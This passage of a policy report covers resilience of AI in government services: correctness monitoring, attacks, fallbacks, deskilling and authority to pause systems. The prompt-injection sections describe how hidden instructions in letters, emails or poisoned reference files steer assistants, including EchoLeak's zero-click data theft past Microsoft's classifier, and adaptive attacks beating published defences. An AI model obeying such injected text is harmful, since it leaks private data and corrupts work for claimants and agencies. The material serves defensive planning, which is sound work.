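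In December 2025 the city's auditors reported that the chatbot still gave inconsistent answers (NYC Comptroller, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, 2025). When they asked about disposing of business rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information. They asked the same question again and it gave a detailed answer. The technology office's weekly report for August had recorded no inconsistent responses.

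The office claimed that 95–99% of answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the August rate as 84.8–92.7%, dividing by the number of questions asked instead of the number of prompts recorded. They added that the office had left out answers it marked as having "room for improvement".

The two sides also disagreed about users' opinions. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 50 of them thumbs-down. The auditors concluded that 71% of those who gave feedback were dissatisfied. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is almost exactly what the same 50 votes would give. Neither percentage measures correctness, because users may approve of wrong answers, as a restaurant owner probably would if told that he may keep the tips.

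In its reply, reproduced in NYC Comptroller (2025), the office complained that the auditors relied on "isolated examples without proportional context". The complaint was reasonable, and the auditors themselves wrote that their test results could not be generalized to the whole system. Grading a random sample of answers against the city's rules would have largely settled the argument.

These figures had little to do with the city's decision to shut down the chatbot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it as a small saving towards closing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". It had been online for more than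 two years, including about 22 months after the first reports of its errors.

### Ways to detect a fall in correctness

Shelby proposes extending a service's impact tolerance to cover correctness as well as downtime, and deciding in advance "how bad is too bad". An agency then has to measure correctness while the service is running. The table compares three methods that use only the incoming letters and outgoing drafts.

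| Method | What the benefits agency would do | Best at detecting | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | Run the same 100 letters every day and check the drafts against agreed answers | A model update | A change in the letters claimants send |
| Comparison of inputs | Compare this month's mix of topics, languages and lengths with the mix in the original test | A change in the letters | Anything that goes wrong with the model or documents |
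| Graded samples | Have staff check randomly chosen drafts against the case file and current rules | A rise in errors from any cause | A small rise, for weeks |

Fixed questions take little effort to reuse once somebody has written the answers, and running each one several times shows how much the outputs vary. The answers must be kept as up to date as the search index. If payment rates rise in April and nobody updates either, the assistant will keep passing the test with last year's figures. Developers can also tune the assistant to the test letters until it does better on them than on real ones.

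The agency can compare inputs without grading any drafts. If letters about job loss made up 5% of the original test and make up 20% of this month's post, the old test results may no longer apply. The comparison doesn't show whether the drafts have got worse, so it makes sense to grade more of them.

Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is considerably harder when an outside company runs the model and may change it without notice. The agency can still see that the drafts are getting worse, but it may not be able to find out why.

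The agency can use these measurements to decide when to act by setting a correctness threshold, which is the error rate it will treat as an outage. Suppose 2% of the assistant's drafts contained a serious error in testing, and the agency sets the threshold at 4%. Once the rate reaches 4%, the agency responds as if the assistant had gone down, even though the assistant is still answering every request. The threshold for drafts can be looser than the limit for letters, because caseworkers correct many drafts before sending them.

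### How many drafts to grade

The error rate in a small sample varies a lot by chance. A single error in 20 drafts makes the rate 5%. The agency therefore has to decide what rates of false alarms and missed problems it can tolerate.

A common choice is a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the true error rate is still 2%, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the test detects this 80% of the time. It is one-sided because the agency is looking only for a rise. The number of drafts it must grade is

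n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Among 390 drafts the agency would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13. If staff grade 20 drafts a day, this takes 20 working days.

Larger rises show up much sooner:

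| Error rate rises from 2% to | Drafts to grade | Working days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 1,400 | 70 |
| 4% | about 390 | 20 |
| 10% | about 40 | 2 |

If the assistant writes 500 drafts a day, it will produce 10,000 in those 20 days, and about 400 of them will contain serious errors instead of the usual 200. So even an agency that monitors carefully will learn that the error rate has doubled only after a few hundred bad drafts.

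The calculation also assumes that the agency knows the original rate exactly. If the 2% is an estimate from a sample, the agency needs about 900 graded drafts from before the change and 900 from after it. That is a strong reason to grade plenty of drafts before launch, when there is less hurry.

New York could have used the same arithmetic. Checking about 150 randomly chosen answers would usually have been enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from the 5% that the city's claim allowed, and the chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in two months.

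### Whether grading costs too much

One objection to grading is that it uses up the staff time agencies buy AI to save. At ten minutes per draft, checking 20 drafts a day would take more than three hours, or nearly half of one caseworker's day.

This objection is weak for a large agency. The number of drafts to grade depends on the error rates and hardly at all on how many letters the agency sends, so an agency that sends 50,000 letters a day needs to grade the same 390 drafts as one that sends 500. An office that sends 25 letters a day would have to grade most of its output, so it might do better to rely on fixed questions and on caseworkers who read every draft closely.

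Automated checks cost far less, but the cheapest ones can be badly misleading. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, in long conversations. Its accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Meanwhile, a score for the stability of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as the wrong answers became more alike, and a score for coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A current model might not collapse like this, but any score that rewards consistency will also reward consistent mistakes. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites work by Pandey in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven ways that AI agents failed in production.

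Those scores are calculated without reference to the right answer. A second AI model can do better if it has the case file and the current payment table, because it can check the amount in the draft against them. It will be less reliable at detecting that the draft should have mentioned a hardship rule. If its payment table is as outdated as the assistant's, it will approve every outdated figure.

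Even an imperfect grader can be useful because it can read every draft. If it flags 80% of the bad drafts and 3% of the good ones, it will flag about 4.5% of all drafts when the true error rate is 2%, and about 6.1% when the rate is 4%. Telling those two figures apart takes about 1,250 drafts, three times as many as human graders need. But at 500 drafts a day, the grader can read that many in three days, while the caseworkers need 20 days.

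This works only while the grader's mistakes stay constant. If a supplier update makes the grader flag 5% of good drafts, the total flagged rises to 6.5%, and the agency will think that errors have more than doubled although the assistant hasn't changed. An update that makes the grader more lenient can hide a real rise. So caseworkers still have to grade some drafts by hand, including ones that the grader has passed, though they can grade far fewer than 20 a day if they accept taking longer to detect a change in the grader.

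## Keeping a service working under attack

Grading random drafts works best for catching accidental errors, which tend to appear in many letters. An attacker may want to change only one letter. If someone alters a single draft on a day when the benefits assistant writes 500 and staff grade 20, there is a 96% chance that the graders won't see it. The agency then depends on the caseworker who sends the letter to notice the change.

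Because prevention sometimes fails, the agency also needs to limit what an intruder can reach, detect the intrusion, continue its essential work and recover. For example, the agency might let the assistant open only the file of the claimant whose letter it is answering, so that an attacker who takes control of the assistant would get one file instead of the whole index.

Organisations differ greatly in how well they detect intruders. Red teams, which attack with the owner's permission, tested two operators of critical infrastructure for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red teams gained domain-level control at both, meaning control of the directory that governs accounts across a network. Only one operator's security team detected and contained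 the initial intrusion. Geller's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that CISA thought the exercises held lessons for many organisations, though two cases cannot show how common either result is.

Engineers call a planned reduction in service "graceful degradation". *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) calls for military software that monitors itself and degrades in this way instead of failing outright. It cautions that methods proven in civilian industries such as car-making and energy still need testing against adversaries. Similarly, a benefits agency's plan for working without its AI assistant may succeed during a provider outage but fail when an intruder has also locked caseworkers out of the case files.

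### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. For example, a letter to the benefits agency might contain instructions meant for the assistant rather than the caseworker.

The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as ordinary text. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. Programmers found a clean way to separate database commands from data, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in a letter, but the model can still misjudge which instructions to follow. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that such attacks on AI agents "may never be fully solved" (Patil, 2026).

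The damage an attacker can do depends on what the assistant can access. If it can read only the letter, the attacker can at worst spoil one draft. If it can also search the case files, it may put another claimant's details into the draft. If it can send email or change payments, it can do so before any caseworker has read what it wrote.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The benefits assistant cannot avoid the first two, because its job is to read letters from the public and look up case files. The third is the easiest to remove, because the agency can let the assistant write only to a caseworker's screen. This would make data theft much harder, but an attacker could still cause errors in the assistant's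 drafts.

Attackers can also add malicious files to the reference documents. Patil cites an experiment in which researchers added five malicious documents to a collection of a million, and their attack succeeded up to 90% of the time against commercial models. The agency therefore has reason to restrict who can add files to its search index as carefully as it guards the payment system.

### EchoLeak

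In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's emails and documents. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, let an attacker steal data by sending the user a single email, without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system of this kind.

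According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the flaw exposed whatever was in Copilot's context, the material available to it when answering. That could include sensitive information from the user's connected Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft already had several defences, including a classifier built to detect injected instructions, but Reddy and Gujral explain that the attack got past them one after another.

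Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June that classed the flaw as critical. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. CISA's assessment, included in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" but the technical impact as "total". The finding of no exploitation probably rests mainly on Microsoft's records, since Microsoft ran the service.

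Microsoft took about four months to repair the flaw after learning of it. An agency could have protected itself in that time by restricting the files that Copilot searched or by switching Copilot off, but the flaw was made public only after the repair. FedRAMP's new repair deadlines are much shorter, but even a few days leave time for an attack.

It is unclear whether EchoLeak affected the versions of Copilot sold to government. The vulnerability record lists only "Microsoft 365 Copilot" and does not separate commercial from government clouds. In its product roadmap, Microsoft (2025) first listed Copilot Chat for GCC High in October 2025, after the flaw was repaired. That version probably arrived too late to have the flaw, but other Copilot products may have been affected, as may Copilot in GCC, Microsoft's less restricted government cloud.

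Microsoft (2026) has since launched a control in its government clouds, including GCC High, to safeguard Copilot prompts that contain sensitive data. The control covers what staff type into Copilot, so it would not by itself stop an instruction that arrives in an email from someone else.

### CivicShield

Patil published CivicShield in March 2026 as a defence for government chatbots. It has seven layers:

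1. limits on what each conversation can access;
2. checks on incoming text;
3. a classifier that judges what the user is trying to do;
4. rules that track the conversation from one message to the next;
5. a detector for unusual behaviour;
6. a comparison of answers from several models;
7. referral to a person.

The argument for layering defences is that an attack has to get through every layer. If four layers each independently missed half of all attacks, about 6% would get through (0.5⁴). Patil calculates that a successful attack can be ten to a hundred times less likely with several layers than with one, even if some of the layers fail together.

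Patil tested only layers 2 to 5, in simulation, on 1,436 scenarios. These included 416 harmful requests from a public benchmark called HarmBench, 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, half of them harmless, and 450 from XSTest that Patil counts as safe. The four layers detected 72.9% of the attacks. They detected every attack in two groups that build up gradually over several messages, which a filter that reads one message at a time may miss. They did worse on the public benchmarks than on scenarios that Patil had written:

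| Benchmark | Detected in the public benchmark | Detected in Patil's own scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 71.2% | 76.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 47.0% | 70.0% |

Patil reports this drop and treats it as a reason to use independent benchmarks. An agency choosing between products should therefore ask who wrote the test questions.

The result also gives little support to the calculated benefit of layering. The four layers missed 27.1% of the attacks, which is less than a fourfold reduction even compared with a single layer that missed every attack. If the four layers were equally good and independent, each would have to miss about 72% of attacks. Either the layers are individually weak or they tend to miss the same attacks. The three untested layers might stop many of the remaining attacks, and the chatbot's own model might refuse some of them.

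False alarms matter too, because they can block members of the public from using a chatbot. The four layers raised an alarm on 13.8% of harmless prompts. Patil reduced the share blocked to 2.9% by blocking only the clearer cases and flagging the doubtful ones. At those rates, a chatbot receiving 10,000 harmless questions a day would block about 290 and flag another 1,090, which someone might have to review. Ordinary questions about parking permits would probably cause fewer false alarms than prompts chosen to test a filter.

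A fixed list of attacks is easier to stop than a person who learns from each failure. Patil cites work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on 12 published defences, most of which were reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got through more than 90% of the time. The public benchmarks consist of requests that a user might type, whereas the benefits assistant is more exposed to instructions hidden in letters and files. The test was a simulation with no real service behind it, so it could not measure how many people would still have got a correct answer during an attack.

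### How quickly an assumed attacker goes out of date

Any security test assumes an attacker with a certain level of skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has shown that this assumption can quickly become outdated. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

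On 1 December AISI reported results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. The times and costs in the table come from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

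| OpenAI model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model had 12 runs. An agency with a similar network could have tested it in July against the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and seen every attack fail. By December its test report would have been badly misleading, even if nobody had changed the network.

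Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run organisation:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly on the simulated machines.
- The software lacked security patches issued from September 2026 onwards.
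- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start.

Other conditions may have made the attack harder, since the network was small and had no real users to deceive and no neglected old systems. AISI also thought that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results. Zero Energy had no cloud services, so it is difficult to say whether an agency whose staff log in through one would be easier or harder to attack.

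The absence of defenders matters most for resilience. A security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours, but CISA's exercises show that it might not. AISI's result is strong evidence about how much a hardened network can prevent, but it provides hardly any about detection or recovery.

The safeguards would make some difference. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can also choose other models. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, and attributed their low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

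The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. The best models can now discover new attack routes themselves, but attackers are mostly using AI to exploit familiar faults faster. An agency that has neglected its passwords and patches should fix those before it worries about new attack routes discovered by GPT-6.2 Astra. Planning only for this autumn's attacks would still be unwise. After AISI's result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

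AISI has tried to measure how fast this happens by estimating the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means nearly tripling in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means a nearly sixfold increase in a year. Newer models have since exceeded those projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An agency that reviews its controls once a year could face much more capable attackers by the next review.

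Irregular, a company that tests models' attacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that success on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". An assessor could use challenges graded in this way to state which level of attack a service has withstood, and repeat the test when models reach the next level.

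### AI on both sides

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on 20 November. The assessment finds that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks but also helps defenders, for example by finding faults in source code and reading through large amounts of network data.

In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices on a large scale. The attacker relied on stolen credentials, and the devices had weak passwords and no second login check. In another, from June, an attacker used several AI agents to test which malicious code would escape detection by security products. Patil cites a December 2025 case in which one person used Claude to breach at least ten Mexican government agencies.

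GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI attacks or defends. An agency that buys an AI tool to watch its network therefore has no standard way to tell whether the tool would detect an intruder. GAO based its assessment on published literature, interviews and a multiday meeting of experts, so it is a better guide to specialists' concerns than to how often attacks succeed.

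One of the 16 policy options GAO lists is a predefined alternative for critical security work, such as rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case an AI tool fails or behaves in unintended ways. This matters because an attacker who disables or misleads the tool that monitors the network also removes the agency's means of detection.

Another option is to require human authorisation before an AI tool takes a consequential action, though this could slow containment. Suppose an intruder is copying 20 case files a minute through the benefits assistant at three in the morning, and the security tool is set up to cut off the assistant's access. If an official takes an hour to approve this, the intruder could copy another 1,200 files. But if the tool is often wrong, letting it act without permission would repeatedly stop the assistant for no reason. The agency could let the tool suspend the assistant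 by itself, since caseworkers can write letters themselves for a few hours, and require a person's approval before it shuts down the payment system.

### What an assessor should report

An assessor who attacks a service to test its resilience should report at least four measures:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal, such as obtaining another claimant's file.
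- **Time to detect:** the time from the attacker's first success until the organisation recognises the attack.
- **Time to contain:** the time from detection until the attacker can do no further damage.
- **Share of essential work completed:** the share of essential tasks due during the attack that staff finish correctly and on time, by any method.

A low success rate per attempt can be falsely reassuring, because attackers may try many times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A small test can also miss a real weakness. If all 30 attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

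The times taken to detect and contain an attack determine how much an intruder can take. If an intruder copies 20 files a minute, an agency that needs three hours to detect the attack and one hour to contain it loses 4,800 files. If it detected the attack in 15 minutes, it would lose 1,500, even with no better prevention. The assessor must also count the attacks that nobody detected. If staff detect four attacks out of ten, in 20 minutes on average, a report that gives only the average time leaves out the six they missed.

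The last measure should include only correct work. If 200 hardship letters fall due during a three-day attack and 190 go out on time, but the attacker has altered the payment in 20 of them, the agency has completed 85% of its essential work, not 95%. The measure also captures work lost to containment, since an agency can stop an attack within seconds by switching everything off but will then send no letters.

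The measures can point in different directions, as they do for these two invented agencies:

| Measure | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 2% | 10% |
| Median time to detect | 9 days | 20 minutes |
| Median time to contain | 2 days | 10 minutes |
| Essential work completed | 40% | 97% |

Agency A is better at keeping attackers out and would score higher in an assessment of prevention alone. Agency B is much more resilient, but even a 30-minute intrusion could be unacceptable if its files named police informants.

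The assessor should also record which AI model carried out the attacks and when, whether its safeguards were on, what access and budget it had, and whether it could change its approach after a failure. Otherwise a reader might take Agency A's 2% as the better result without knowing that Agency A was tested against GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Agency B against GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

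## Fallbacks and people who can take over

Agency B, in the invented comparison, completed 97% of its essential work during an attack. It could do so only because its staff had a fallback, or a way to manage without the AI. The benefits agency could prepare four kinds:

| Fallback | What the agency would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Send the letters to a second supplier's model | It may draft less well, or fail for the same reason |
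| Simpler software | Fill in standard letters using fixed rules and the payment table | It can't handle unusual cases |
| Manual work | Have caseworkers write the letters themselves | It is slow and needs trained staff |
| Planned suspension | Stop routine letters, tell claimants and extend their deadlines | Work piles up, and some claimants can't wait |

An agency can combine different fallbacks. For example, caseworkers might write the hardship letters, software might produce the standard ones, and everything else could wait. The State Department switched to another model when it lost access to Claude.

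Simpler software is easy to lose by accident. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rules engine for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm switches off the old engine, it has nothing to go back to. Keeping the engine costs money, and somebody has to update rules that nobody normally uses.

### What makes a fallback real

Shelby's main claim about continuity is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Manual work counts only if the organisation staffs it, the staff can still do the job without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep their skills. Otherwise Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". A public agency also needs access to its records and someone with the authority to switch to manual work.

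Suppose the benefits agency plans for 60 caseworkers to write hardship letters by hand if the assistant fails. When it does, only 25 of them still work there, and 10 of those have never calculated a payment themselves. The case files open only through the assistant's search page, which is also down. Nobody below the head of claims may order the switch to manual work, and she is on a flight. A morning's practice would have exposed all of these problems, which an assessor would have missed by only reading the plan.

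Shelby wants services to have a way to continue, at least in reduced form, when an AI component fails, unless that component matters little and is easy to replace. This is too strict for some services, which can reasonably plan to stop instead. The licensing office in the earlier example, whose customers can wait a week, has little reason to pay people to stand by in case its chatbot fails for a day. The Office of Personnel Management also didn't need a substitute when it lost Claude during an early trial.

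However, even a suspension needs resources, because somebody has to tell the public, extend the deadlines and deal with the requests that arrive in the meantime. Shelby also warns that a minor component can gradually become part of a critical service, so an office that could once stop may no longer be able to. The claim therefore holds in a slightly different form, which is that an agency has to resource whatever its plan assumes, including a suspension.

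### The backlog after an outage

A backlog can last much longer than the outage that caused it. Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases every working day. Its AI system fails for five days, during which staff process 3,000 cases a day by hand. The number left waiting is

5 × (10,000 − 3,000) = 35,000

The restored system can process 12,000 cases a day, but 10,000 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day. Clearing it takes

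35,000 ÷ (12,000 − 10,000) = 17.5 days

The five-day outage causes 22.5 days of disruption, because each day without the system adds 3.5 days of catching up. If the office has decided that the public can bear nine days of disruption in total, it has to restore the system within two days.

How long each person waits depends on the order in which the office handles cases. If it always takes the oldest case first, nobody waits more than 3.5 days longer than usual. If the restored system handles each day's new cases first and uses only its spare capacity on the backlog, some people who applied during the outage wait 17.5 days. The second method could make an office miss a promised deadline of ten working days that it could have met with the first.

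The figures change with the office's capacity:

| Cases a day by hand | Cases a day once restored | Waiting after five days | Days to clear | Longest extra wait, oldest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 50,000 | 25 | 5 days |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 | 17.5 | 3.5 days |
| 3,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 7 | 3.5 days |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 10 | 2 days |

The office could reach 15,000 a day if its caseworkers kept working by hand after the system came back, provided they weren't needed to run it. This would clear the backlog much sooner but wouldn't shorten the longest wait, which depends on how much work staff can do during the outage.

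An impact tolerance of "five days without the system" would leave out most of what the public experiences. The office would do better to limit the longest wait and the number of cases waiting. If it limits the backlog to 20,000 cases, the backlog will reach that limit before the end of the third day, so managers know they need extra staff by then. Urgent cases need a tighter limit. If 1,000 of the daily cases are urgent, staff can process all of them by hand, but only if they can identify the urgent ones without the AI that normally sorts the post.

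### Staff cuts and human review

Managers may be tempted to cut manual capacity because it looks idle while the AI works. In another of Shelby's examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and a staffed contact centre could take over if the assistant failed. Shelby's main concern is that the firm will shrink the contact centre until it can no longer take over.

Some federal officials say they are already short of people. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable". He blamed a lack of staff and contract support, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back, but would let AI agents run without a person only if they had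 "minimal privileges, minimal role" and the agency had sound risk management, had analysed its networks and kept a protected buffer zone around them.

Other officials at the event had different priorities. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun given to a child, saying that the person who gives it remains responsible. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said the agency used only specific models so that it could trust their output, and monitored them continuously. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said the library had created an "AI ops" role for the operational work behind staff experiments.

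Rojas's conditions would limit the damage an agent could do, but they wouldn't give the department a way to do the agent's work if it stopped. Taking over usually needs more people than reviewing. For example, a caseworker might check a draft letter in two minutes but need 20 minutes to write one. So an agency that can't afford reviewers probably can't afford a manual fallback either, unless the work can wait.

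Rojas was speaking as a security official and gave no staffing figures, so his remark is weak evidence about benefits offices or hospitals. OMB's rules for high-impact uses still call for human oversight.

Switching to another model takes technical staff, who are also scarce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. It was unclear how many recently hired AI specialists had lost their jobs in the staff cuts, but new employees were the easiest to dismiss.

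### Whether skill fades

A fully staffed fallback may still fail if the staff have forgotten how to do the work. The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

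The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was not randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects objections to the study: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

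| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they used AI, but their performance without it was about the same as at the start, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer after the AI was removed. All the doctors also kept handling the instrument and inspecting the bowel themselves while they had AI, so they got much more practice than a caseworker whose assistant writes the whole letter.

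*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. People who had used AI and then lost it without warning, as they would in an outage, did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In a task with fractions, they solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had AI, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The experiments tested general skills rather than jobs that people had done for years, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced caseworkers.

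Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was removed, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. People who reasoned more for themselves improved more. The participants chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the people themselves, although the researchers used a statistical model to separate out initial ability. Still, an agency that judges its fallback by how well caseworkers perform with the assistant will probably overestimate how well they would manage without it.

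In the backlog example, a modest loss of speed would matter less than a loss of staff. If staff worked a fifth more slowly, they would process 2,400 cases a day by hand and clear the backlog in 19 days instead of 17.5. If two-thirds of them had left, clearing it would take 22.5 days. A loss of accuracy could do more harm than either, because staff who are out of practice might send out wrong payments that nobody else checks.

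*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can keep a worker involved in a task the AI does better. The firm loses output now, but the worker gains skill by doing the task. For the benefits agency, half a day of practice a month without the assistant would take up about 2.5% of each caseworker's time. The loss of output would be smaller than that, because caseworkers would still get some work done in that half-day.

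### Who may pause a system

A fallback helps only once someone decides to switch to it. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that agencies should decide, before deploying a system, who can stop it. He wants agencies to name people who can halt the system or narrow its use without a long internal review, and to keep records of who approved what. He also wants contracts to give agencies logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene.

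Some agencies have named officials who decide whether to stop an AI use. Under HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the acting Chief AI Officer works with the officials who oversee a high-impact use to decide whether to waive a requirement, pause the use or halt it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the Chief AI Officer at Veterans Affairs and the chief information officer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can suspend or terminate AI uses that lack the minimum safeguards.

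These powers deal mainly with failures to comply. They don't define what a supervisor may do when the drafts start quoting the wrong payment late on a Friday. HHS's plan also doesn't provide for continuing the work while a tool is off.

The backlog figures can help an agency decide how senior someone must be to pause the system. The office's system handles 10,000 cases in an eight-hour day, or 1,250 an hour. If it starts getting one in ten cases wrong, waiting an hour to pause it produces 125 wrong decisions. Pausing it for an hour while staff work by hand adds 875 cases to the backlog, which the restored system clears in less than half a day. The office could therefore let any shift supervisor pause the system for an hour, and require the head of claims to approve a longer stop. Restarting it should require more evidence than pausing it, such as a fresh set of correctly answered test cases.

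### What agencies have published about fail-safes

M-25-21 requires fail-safes for high-impact AI where practicable, and agencies report on them in public inventories. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer a multiple-choice question about whether a use has an appropriate fail-safe, but only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

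AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counted agencies' answers about fail-safes for the 445 high-impact uses in the government's combined inventory for 2025. Agencies reported an established fail-safe for 37 uses and one in progress for 81, marked ten as not applicable, and gave no answer for 317. A missing answer doesn't mean there is no fail-safe, and many of these uses were not yet deployed. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk-management information, though not necessarily the answer about fail-safes.

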